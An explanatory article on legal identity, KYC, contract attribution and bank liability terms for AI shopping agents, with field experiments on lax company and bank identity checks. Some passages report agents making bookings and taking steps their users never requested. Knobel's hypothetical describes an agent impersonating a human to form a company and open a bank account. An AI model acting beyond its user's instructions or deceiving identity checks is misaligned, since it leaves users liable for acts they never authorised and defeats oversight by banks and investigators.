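# Why autonomous AI agents depend on some human's bank account and legal identity

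## What an AI agent needs from a person to buy something

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders, with little or no step-by-step human direction. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, each released a consumer agent that can shop.

An AI agent cannot buy anything in its own name. A purchase needs a buyer who owns the money, owes the price until it is paid and can sue if the product is faulty, and the law allows only legal persons to fill that role. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court as claimant or defendant. Software is not a legal person, so an agent must place orders using a legal person's account, name and address.

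*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) states that every action of today's agents "ultimately depends on a human intermediary" who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. It is a computer-science paper, not a legal authority, and it advocates ending this dependence by giving agents their own wallets on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no bank runs). The observation is still easy to accept, but it doesn't establish that somebody will always be there to answer for what an agent buys.

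The statement that an agent needs an accountable person to buy something contains two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that an agent needs somebody's identity to get money and goods. The second is that this person is accountable, meaning that a seller, a court or the police could find them and make them pay or answer for the purchase. The first could be true without the second, because a real identity could belong to someone who is untraceable, has no money, or is a stranger who never heard of the order.

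### Persons and agents in law

An entity is a legal person if courts recognise it as a holder of rights and duties, which has little to do with intelligence. A dormant company with no staff is a legal person, but even the most capable AI model is not.

A bank balance is a debt. If a customer has $400 in an account, the bank owes the customer $400, and the customer can sue for it. If the customer were software, the bank would owe the money to nobody. If an agent somehow ordered a printer on its own credit and didn't pay, the seller would have nobody to sue and no property in the agent's name to seize. Punishment wouldn't help either because, as Xu points out, nobody can imprison an agent or meaningfully fine it.

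The word "agent" can cause some confusion here because it has an older legal meaning. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. An office manager who buys supplies for a firm is one example. If the manager orders a printer with the firm's authority, the contract binds the firm and the seller, but if the manager only pretends to have authority, the seller may be able to recover its loss from the manager personally. An AI agent can place the same order, but the seller can't sue it. The word "principal" is easier to apply to AI. It means the person or firm an AI agent acts for, and to whom the law may attribute the agent's acts.

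Suppose the owner of a small US company tells an AI agent to find and buy an office printer, and the agent chooses one for $400. Somebody has to open an account, the money has to reach the seller, the buyer has to accept the seller's terms, and a carrier has to deliver the printer. Each step puts somebody's name on a record, but how carefully anyone checks that name varies a great deal.

### Opening the account

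The company opened its bank account before it had the agent, perhaps years before, and this is normally the only point in the purchase when anyone checks identity documents. The check is called Know Your Customer, or KYC. In the US, 31 CFR 1020.220, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), requires each bank to have a written programme with procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity.

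The bank must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, street address and identification number before it opens an account. For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number. For anyone else, it can be the number of a passport or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and carries a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank needs a company's name, taxpayer number and physical location, such as its principal place of business. For credit cards, the bank may collect these details from a third party instead of from the customer.

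The bank must also verify the customer's details within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can check a person's driver's licence or passport, or documents showing that a company exists, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. It may also verify details without documents, by comparing them with a credit bureau's files or a public database, or by checking references with other banks. The bank must have procedures for when to refuse or close an account because it cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, and for when to file a suspicious activity report. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes so that investigators can still identify the customer.

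This check is stricter than those described below, though it stops well short of certainty. The rule requires risk-based procedures "to the extent reasonable and practicable". When the customer is a company, the minimum requirements mostly concern the company itself. The bank has to gather information on the individuals who control the account only if its own risk assessment calls for it and other methods have failed to verify the customer. A neighbouring rule in the eCFR partly fills this gap by requiring banks to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and, on a risk basis, to keep customer information up to date, including information on a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

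Banks often ask for more than the minimum. When a corporation opens an account, Chase requires an officer, such as the president or secretary, to be present with two forms of identification, one of them issued by a government. The corporation must provide its employer identification number and certified articles of incorporation, plus proof of good standing if it registered more than a year ago. Chase also asks for the full name, home address, date of birth and tax number of everyone who owns 10% or more. Some private corporations can apply online, but their representative needs a state driver's licence or identity card and may have to scan it. An AI agent could fill in the online form, but it would still need a person's licence or identity card.

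Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 have a similar effect to the US rule, but they don't list the details a bank must collect from an individual. They require the bank to identify the customer and verify the identity from a reliable source independent of the customer. For a private company, the bank must obtain the name, registration number and registered office, and take reasonable measures to establish who the directors are and to verify anyone who owns or controls more than 25%. Unlike the US text, the regulations also require the bank to identify any person who claims to act on the customer's behalf and to confirm that person's authority. This clause was written for bookkeepers and family members with a power of attorney. On its face, it doesn't reach an AI agent that has the firm's login, because the agent is not a person and the bank sees its customer signing in.

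### Paying

To pay for the printer through an ordinary online checkout, the agent needs a card number, an expiry date, a security code and usually a name and billing address. It doesn't need to show a passport at this point. The seller's payment provider sends these details through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which checks whether the card is active, whether $400 is available and whether the purchase looks like fraud.

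When the account was opened, the bank tried to establish that the named customer exists and is who they claim to be. At checkout, the bank that issued the card instead checks whether the card details match an open account in good standing. The seller learns whether the payment was approved, and generally has no duty to find out who the buyer is.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced an additional layer for the company's own agents, which lets them pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the owner adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the agent had permission to buy. The card network then issues a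 payment token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent and the seller see only the stand-in, but the real card is charged, as Pogorelec (2026) explained in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

So the cardholder is the person on record for the $400, and the new evidence is a scan on the cardholder's phone. The scan is decent evidence that the person who unlocks that phone agreed to buy this printer at this price. But the bank learns nothing new about who that person is, and still relies on the identity check from when the account was opened.

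Sellers do run their own checks at this point, mostly for fraud. OpenAI warned that these systems may flag an agent's legitimate purchase and decline or cancel it. Pogorelec thought most of the work would fall to retailers, since shops that tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones. But a fraud filter scores how suspicious an order looks, so an order can pass without anyone at the shop learning the buyer's true identity.

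### Agreeing to the seller's terms

The buyer accepts the seller's terms on returns, warranties and disputes by ticking a box or through a line of small print near the "buy" button. The terms need a party on the other side, and the site records either the name and email address on the order or the customer account the agent used to sign in. Usually nobody checks whether whoever placed the order had authority to buy for the firm. Sellers didn't usually check long before AI either, when the buyer might have been an intern, because they have no reason to ask about a $400 order if the payment clears and nobody disputes it.

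Some sellers do care whether the customer is software. Constantin reported that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets. Schwab and JPMorgan were also blocking AI agents. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, opened its checkout to Meta's agent, Muse, while Amazon shut Muse out (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

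OpenAI asks willing sellers to support Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, so that they can recognise its agents. The printer shop can use such a signature to confirm that the visitor is a particular company's software, but the signature alone doesn't identify the firm that wants the printer. An agent can also visit without a signature. According to the trade site PPC Land, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code and found three ways for it to check out. In one of them, Muse uses an automated web browser to type card details into the seller's form, so the order may look to the seller much like any other.

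### Taking delivery

The carrier needs a name and an address for the label, which the seller supplies from the order form. The driver only has to reach the address. Unless the seller has paid for a signature, the driver may well leave a printer on the doorstep or with a receptionist or neighbour, and the proof of delivery may be a photograph of the box. A signature mostly shows that someone at the address took the parcel. US carriers check wine deliveries more closely, requiring an adult to sign and show identification.

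Unlike digital goods, physical goods need a delivery address, which somebody must control. That person need not be the principal, because it's possible to pay a stranger to receive a parcel and forward it.

The checks therefore get weaker as the purchase gets closer to the goods. The only serious identity check took place at the bank, when the account was opened. The card payment relies on that check, the seller relies on the card payment, and the driver relies on the label. How firmly the printer can be linked to a real person depends on how good the bank's check was and how well the firm has guarded its card and passwords since. If the identity given to the bank was borrowed, stolen or invented, the later steps are not designed to detect it.

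### How consumer agents use connected accounts

In late 2026, an agent usually works through accounts that the user has connected, and it supplies almost nothing of its own for these steps.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that its agents, called Dots, were available worldwide on ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper subscription, as well as on the more expensive Pro plan and on business plans. In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with logins from a password manager, and that Plus subscribers in the US now get the wallet as well. To buy the printer, a dot would therefore use its owner's subscription, card and shop login.

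Meta's agent Muse also buys things through its user's accounts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and can use the user's credentials from secure storage without seeing them. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. Muse can pay through the user's account with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the roughly one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method the user saved in Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), on sites with Shopify's Shop Pay the delivery address also comes from storage, and each purchase needs separate approval even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a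 card.

Agents have even less access to money in a bank account. When OpenAI let users link bank accounts to ChatGPT in May 2026, the chatbot could analyse balances and transactions but could not move funds (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, a small exception to the general rule that agents borrow what they need from a person. An agent could then fill in the email field on the printer shop's order form with its own address, although that address would not give the shop a person or company it could sue.

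It is unclear how much these products show about autonomous agents, because a person still approves each purchase. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds payment instruments (including payment credentials a user has delegated), plans and executes transactions independently, and does so without human approval for each transaction. Dots and Muse do not meet the last condition when they shop. The survey also describes levels of autonomy. At the first supervised level, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At the next, it has a broad range and humans review periodically, and at the top, humans set only high-level goals and constraints.

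OpenAI plans to give agents more freedom to buy. Constantin reported that it expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. An owner who had authorised "office equipment, up to $500 a month" would have approved the $400 printer without ever seeing it. The card and the name on the order would be the same as before, but the record of consent would be much vaguer, and everyone would rely on that record if the owner said the printer was a mistake.

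Such disputes can arise even without full delegation. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained of Muse taking actions they had not requested. A booking can commit a user before any money moves, so an approval screen at checkout might not catch it. The business would have a real customer's name on file, but that would not determine whether the customer owes anything or can make Meta pay.

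## The view that every purchase leads back to a responsible person

When an agent books something its user never asked for, it can look as though nobody made the decision. Commercial lawyers have long had an answer to this, which is that the booking belongs to whoever put the software to work. On this view, it is reassuring that an agent has to use somebody else's account, because the account leads to a person who must answer for the purchase. The argument has four steps:

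1. Only legal persons can own money, hold accounts and make contracts.
2. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can buy things only through the account, and in the name, of someone who is.
3. The law treats the agent's act as that person's own act, even if the person never saw the order.
4. Every purchase therefore leads back to a legal person who owes the price and whom the seller can sue for it.

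The argument doesn't depend on how capable the agent is or whether it has anything like intentions. A better model might buy more things, and more unusual ones, but the charges would still go to the same account. Most of the dispute is about the third step, attribution, in which the law treats an act as the act of a particular person.

### Duties among human beings

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, is one of the best-known defenders of the general idea. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the mistake of imagining a little person inside a robot or program who makes its choices. Balkin argued that because no such person exists, laws should govern the people and companies that build and use these systems.

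Ian Ayres and Balkin developed the point in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on intent, and a program has no intentions in the human sense, so a firm might escape liability by giving a program an employee's work. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's conduct against objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use the program responsible, so that a firm could not lighten its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

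Balkin, then, asks how to allocate duties among human beings. His position ensures that the law can always find some human being who could be assigned the duty, but the four-step argument needs a stronger claim, because this one doesn't single out the account holder. If an agent makes a bad purchase, the law could make the account holder pay, but it could also choose the company that runs the agent or the company that trained the model. Balkin's claim is also about what the law ought to do, so the argument still needs support from actual rules.

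Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant reached a compatible conclusion in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), which considers what would happen if the law made robots or software legal persons. They thought people would use such entities to shield themselves from liability, and that claimants could end up suing something with no money. They argued that denying software legal personhood helps to keep humans answerable.

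### How contract law treats an order nobody expected

Suppose the owner of the printer company asks for one printer at $400 and the agent orders forty, for $16,000. The owner never sees the order, and the shop's software accepts it, so no human on either side has reviewed the contract.

American law has had rules for this since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has enacted it, and New York has its own statute on electronic records and signatures. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that starts actions or responds to electronic messages on its own, without an individual reviewing what it does. The official comments call it a tool and start from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for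 the results. Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the sense of agency law.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, so the order for forty printers is not void merely because nobody read it. Section 9 determines whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the shop can prove in any manner, including by showing that a password or other security procedure reliably indicates who sent the order. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of to the person operating or programming it.

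On this reading, the printer company ordered forty printers. It could still invoke the ordinary law of mistake, but that law rarely helps when the other side had no reason to notice the mistake. Section 10 of UETA can also release an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, for example by typing 40 instead of 4 on a site that gives no chance to correct it. On its face, the section does not cover a mistake by the buyer's own program.

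UETA's drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. But the comments to section 2 raise the possibility that artificial intelligence would produce programs able to act autonomously and even write new instructions for themselves, and they leave courts free to interpret the definition to cover such programs.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". But the Act contains no test for deciding when an action is attributable. For the forty printers, it removes one objection to the contract, but state law still determines whose contract it is.

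Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal, because both must be legal persons. The *Restatement* classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other malfunctioning tool.

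Treating a program as a tool can leave its owner worse off than with a human assistant. If an office manager had permission to buy one printer and ordered forty, the company might not be bound by the contract, as long as it had done nothing to make the shop believe that the manager had wider authority. But if a program is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the company loses that defence unless a court applies the rules on authority by analogy.

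The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unforeseen actions in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Under article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

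The owner could probably show that the order for forty printers was unexpected. But shops do receive orders that large, and this shop had little reason to suspect a mistake, so the company would probably have to pay. If the agent had instead offered $40,000 for a single $400 printer, the shop could hardly have believed that the buyer meant it, and under article 8 it could not hold the company to that price.

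The Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the software. They found no attempt to exploit such a mistake and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the price would have recognised a serious error.

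The majority's approach suits a program whose author fixed its responses in advance, which was how the court understood B2C2's software. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that orders forty printers, because no programmer wrote down that decision and the owner may have typed only one sentence.

The law supports the argument fairly well in disputes between buyer and seller. It usually holds the person who used the software responsible for an order they didn't foresee, and the main exception depends on what the seller knew. The law was much less settled in 2026 for disputes between a customer and a bank.

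### The October restrictions

Large American financial firms began to restrict Muse and Dots within weeks of their release. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said in the same week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money. Authorised connections could still read balances.

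The restrictions differed in detail. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can give some outside services limited, read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, and intends to keep outside agents off its systems until it builds its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

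Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as the client, but it lets clients connect AI models through a channel it controls. Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that some clients trade this way, although the models cannot move money.

Some of the firms' reasons cast doubt on the view that someone is always responsible. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, explained the blocks partly by saying that it was unclear who would be responsible if something went wrong, since neither the firm nor the client controls an outside agent, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026). Bank of America planned to keep its restrictions while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, Albu reported, and officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous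 systems and who is liable when a transaction goes wrong.

A defender of the argument can accept that it is uncertain which person will pay and still be certain that some person will. But the uncertainty shows that attribution is harder for a bank than for the printer shop. The shop needs to know whether it has a contract, whereas the bank needs to know whether its customer authorised a particular payment, and the customer may have given the agent only a vague goal, such as finding a better savings rate. In remarks reported in 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described the complaint the bank wants to avoid, in which a customer comes back to say that money has left the account, that they don't know why or where it went, and that an agent did it all.

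The banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and an agent could move a customer's money to an account that does. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, by the estimate Albu cited. That risk would have been reason enough to block agents, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how much the banks doubt that customers can answer for their agents.

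The October statements were mostly about agents that sign in to an account. An agent that types card details into a shop's checkout page doesn't sign in to the bank, so these restrictions would not normally stop it from buying the printer.

### Citi's Section H and similar terms

In the weeks that followed, banks themselves began to hold customers liable for the losses. Bank of America emailed customers in late October, asking them not to share passwords with AI assistants and warning that those who did were "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*).

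Citi (2026) went further in November, when it added a Section H on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. The section defines an AI agent very broadly, as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" on the customer's behalf, so both Muse and a simple script would count. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

The section cautions customers against using such agents, then sets out what happens if they do. If a customer gives an agent their login details or any other access to the account, Citi will treat whatever the agent does there as authorised by the customer. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. Citi accepts no obligation to investigate, even if the agent's actions contradict the customer's prompts.

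If the login details that the customer gave the agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed" to other people or agents, Citi will also consider anything done with them as authorised by the customer. For example, if an owner gives an agent the password to the company's Citi account, and a thief breaks into the agent developer's systems and uses the password to send $16,000 abroad, Citi would consider the transfer authorised by the owner under Section H.

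The section's sentence about errors and excess of authority applies "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", and consumer law may override the terms in some cases. Business customers agree to even broader terms in Section J, where they accept responsibility for unauthorised access through their login by employees, associates or third parties, whether or not an AI agent is involved.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder than Citi's text. In it, the bank states that requests arriving through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and that it may block some tools. The agreement itself seems firmer. In *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, Faisal (2026) quotes a new Section 15 under which the agent's instructions count as "initiated and authorized directly by you,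 without further verification".

PNC and Citizens, two other large US banks, also changed their terms, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Wikitree. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, noted that several of the largest American banks were tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants.

These clauses extend an older practice. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, let customers appoint human delegates to use an account. It treated every transaction a delegate made as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend", and made the customer solely responsible for supervising the delegate. Card agreements contain similar rules. Citibank's older terms for a Macy's store card require the holder to pay for purchases by anyone the holder allowed to use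 the account, even if the holder never meant to be responsible for them. Such a card agreement matters more for the printer than Section H does, because Section H covers only what an agent does through Citi's website and app.

In May, the broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without asking for approval each time, Cohen reported. Robinhood keeps the agent's funds separate, sets limits and provides a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Citi does not share Robinhood's willingness to let agents in, but it agrees that the customer should pay if one makes a mistake.

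### Who pays and who was in control

All of these rules depend on someone having given the agent access or used it. Section H applies to a customer who shared a password or otherwise gave an agent access. The UNCITRAL text attributes an action to the person who used the system, and UETA attributes it to the person whose act it was. In an ordinary purchase, this person is also the account holder, and the four-step argument assumes that this is always so. But if a thief opens an account with a stolen identity and has an agent shop with it, the account is in the name of someone who never used the agent, while the rules attribute the purchase to the thief, whose name is not on the account.

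The fact that a customer must pay is poor evidence that the customer was in control, even when a real customer willingly shared a password. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that banks found agents inside customer accounts in autumn 2026, and that many banks could not tell whether the user had directed the agent's actions. One executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent with a user's authority from one that had gained access without it. Some agents had contacted call centres or apparently taken other steps that their users had not requested. Most of this came from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The numbers may also still be small. Cohen quoted Wurster as saying that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week.

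Under terms like Section H, the bank can decide who bears the loss without finding out what happened. Suppose the printer company's statement shows a $16,000 transfer. The owner may have asked for it, the agent may have misread an instruction, or a stranger may have used a leaked password. Citi would count the transfer as authorised in each case. Section I contains a similar rule for human users, under which Citi undertakes to carry out instructions that arrive with the right credentials "regardless of the identity of the individual" who is signed in. The statement therefore shows who lost the $16,000, but it is much less useful for finding out who decided to send it or preventing a repeat.

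The older arrangement for human helpers made it easier to trace a payment to the person who made it. Wells Fargo required each delegate to enrol separately, with a unique username and password, so that its records could show whether the owner or the bookkeeper had made a payment. An agent that signs in with the owner's password appears in those records as the owner.

Defenders of the argument can reply that none of this matters much as long as the loss falls on somebody who could have prevented it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economic analysis of law, Guido Calabresi argued that the law should tend to place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that seems to be the account holder, who chooses the agent, writes its instructions, sets its spending limit and can revoke its access. Placing the loss there would not require anyone to reconstruct what happened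 inside the software. It would also give an owner who knows that the company will have to pay for forty printers good reason to pick an agent that asks before it buys, or to give it a card with a $500 limit.

This is a good reply for ordinary customers, who probably account for most agent purchases today. Robinhood's separate funds and kill switch show that a firm can hold customers responsible for a loss and also give them ways to limit it. But customers can respond to a rule only if they know about it. Wells Fargo told customers that they didn't need to take any action, and that the new agreement would apply if they kept using its services. Wurster said in October that few Schwab clients seemed interested in giving agents their credentials, but that could mean either that they were cautious or that they hadn't tried the products yet. The November terms are only weeks old, so it is too early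 to know whether they have made anyone more careful.

The reply is weaker when passwords leak from a developer's servers. An owner can decide not to share a password, but once an agent has it, the owner can do little about the security of those servers. The developer could prevent a leak more cheaply, yet it is not a party to Citi's agreement with the customer, and nothing in Section H makes it pay. A bank that can pass such losses to customers also has less reason to find out who is using their passwords, although the October blocks show that banks still have other reasons to keep agents out. If the aim is to make people careful, the terms that banks wrote for themselves may not be the best answer to Balkin's question about how to divide duties among human beings.

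The threat of a loss also deters only people who have something to lose. A customer with savings and a good credit record will probably hesitate to share a password. Someone who is paid $100 to open an account and hand over the login may have no money in it for a bank or a seller to take.

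## The view that borrowed and stolen identities break the link

If someone takes the $100, opens an account and hands over the login, and an AI agent then uses the account to buy the $400 printer, the bank may have done everything right. The applicant was a real person with a genuine passport, and the payment clears. But anyone who traces the payment will find somebody who didn't choose the printer, never received it and may not know about the purchase.

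Cases like this are the basis of an objection to the view that every purchase leads back to a responsible person. An identity check can establish that a person with the applicant's name exists, and sometimes that the applicant looks like the passport photograph, but not who will give the instructions once the account is open. If the person it identified doesn't control the account, every later record will name the wrong person too.

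The objection does not conflict with the legal rules on attribution. Those rules can still hold a thief responsible for what an agent buys in a stranger's name, but someone has to find the thief first.

In ordinary identity fraud, a human decides to commit the fraud. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, considered a case where an AI agent makes that decision in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. In his example, a person asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoes to test their appeal, and it impersonates a human to form a company and open a bank account. Alternatively, it hires a nominee (a person listed in the records in place of whoever is really in control), which would leave a human involved "only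 nominally".

Knobel was speculating about the near future, and whether an agent could pass a bank's checks unaided is a separate question. But his example shows how AI could strengthen the objection, because an investigator who got past the false name might find only a user who had asked for a shoe design.

### Lent, rented, stolen and invented identities

The name on an account can mislead in four main ways, which leave an investigator with very different chances of finding whoever is in control.

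A lent identity belongs to a real person who lets someone they know use it. The owner of the printer company might let a brother's agent shop with the company card. The owner's name is on the record, and the owner knows who the real user is, though perhaps not what the user is buying. An investigator can ask the owner, but that may not be enough if the user is abroad and out of reach. Fortune (2024) reported that US authorities arrested Minh Phuong Vong in Maryland on charges of fraudulently obtaining a job at an American company. According to prosecutors, remote workers overseas did the job while posing as him.

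In a rental, the person named on the record is paid for the use of their name or account. Some of these people are nominees, and others are money mules, who receive money in their own accounts and pass it on. They usually know that they are fronting for somebody but may never learn who, since their only contact may be an intermediary. An investigator then has to go through the intermediary as well.

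*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the case of Lu Zhang, the director on paper of a New Zealand company that had leased a plane. Thai authorities found North Korean weapons on the plane in 2009. A New Zealand court convicted Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her when it became clear that she knew of no other crimes. The GT Group, which had set up the company, had otherwise acted legally under New Zealand law. The company record led to a real person, but she could tell the court very little about the weapons.

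A stolen identity also leads to a real person, but one who knew nothing about the theft. The victim may find out only when a lender demands payment or a tax bill arrives. An investigator who starts from the name will reach the victim and then have to start again from other traces, such as the delivery address or the account that received the money. But victims have a reason to complain, and their complaints often reveal the theft.

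To create a synthetic identity, a fraudster invents a person, often by combining a real taxpayer number with a false name and date of birth. The record then names someone who doesn't exist and so can't answer questions or complain about a bill. The real holder of the number might eventually notice, but that could take years if the holder is a child. An investigator again has only the surrounding traces to work with, and may start later because nobody has reported a crime.

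So a seller learns much less from an account in somebody's name if it doesn't know which kind of identity is behind the account. An investigator can usually trace a lent name to whoever is in control within a step or two, but has nobody to question when the name is synthetic.

### Experiments with anonymous companies and bank accounts

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, gathered some of the best evidence on how carefully firms check their customers by posing as customers. They wrote to firms that form companies for clients and asked for shell companies, which have no real business but can still own property and hold bank accounts. International standards on money laundering require these firms to verify the customer's identity. If they don't, the police and anyone else will find it very hard to trace the owner later.

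*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of this experiment. In 2010–11, the team found 3,773 firms through internet searches and sent them 7,146 emails from fictitious consultants. The consultants gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The team randomly assigned riskier and safer customer profiles to firms to see whether they treated these customers differently. The second round, in 2020–21, used about 5,400 emails.

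| Outcome, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated copy of photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for a plain copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 616 emails, under a tenth of those sent, drew an offer to form a company without any identification. Such offers made up 22% of the replies in that round and about a quarter in the second. The team calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would need to approach to get one such offer. It was 11 in the first round and 10 in the second, despite a decade of tighter rules.

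The difference between 11 and 10 is too small to matter much, and the two lists of firms differed. The experiment therefore can't show that checks got worse, though it is hard to argue that they got better.

Rich countries did worse than the tax havens they often criticise. In the first round, a customer needed about 10 approaches in countries belonging to the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies, against more than 25 in offshore centres. Most American firms ignored the emails, but of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company without requiring identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found firms in OECD countries significantly less compliant.

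*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reported that mentioning international law to firms had no significant effect on their compliance, while offering to pay them a premium reduced it. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to ask for the proper documents.

These offers were made by email, and the experimenters did not buy the companies. A company that can't open a bank account is also of limited use for buying printers, so the team tested banks in a later experiment.

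For that study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real companies and asked internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. According to the abstract of the study's replication data, they formed a dozen companies and sent over 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks. Some companies came from places that banks associate with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Their stated revenue ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

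Banks are supposed to scrutinize riskier customers more closely, but they distinguished only slightly between risky and harmless companies in how often they replied, how often they offered an account and how they identified the owner. More revenue made no difference. Findley and colleagues suggested that banks follow fixed routines and don't assess each customer separately. Signs of terrorist financing did have some effect, as banks replied less often and refused more often.

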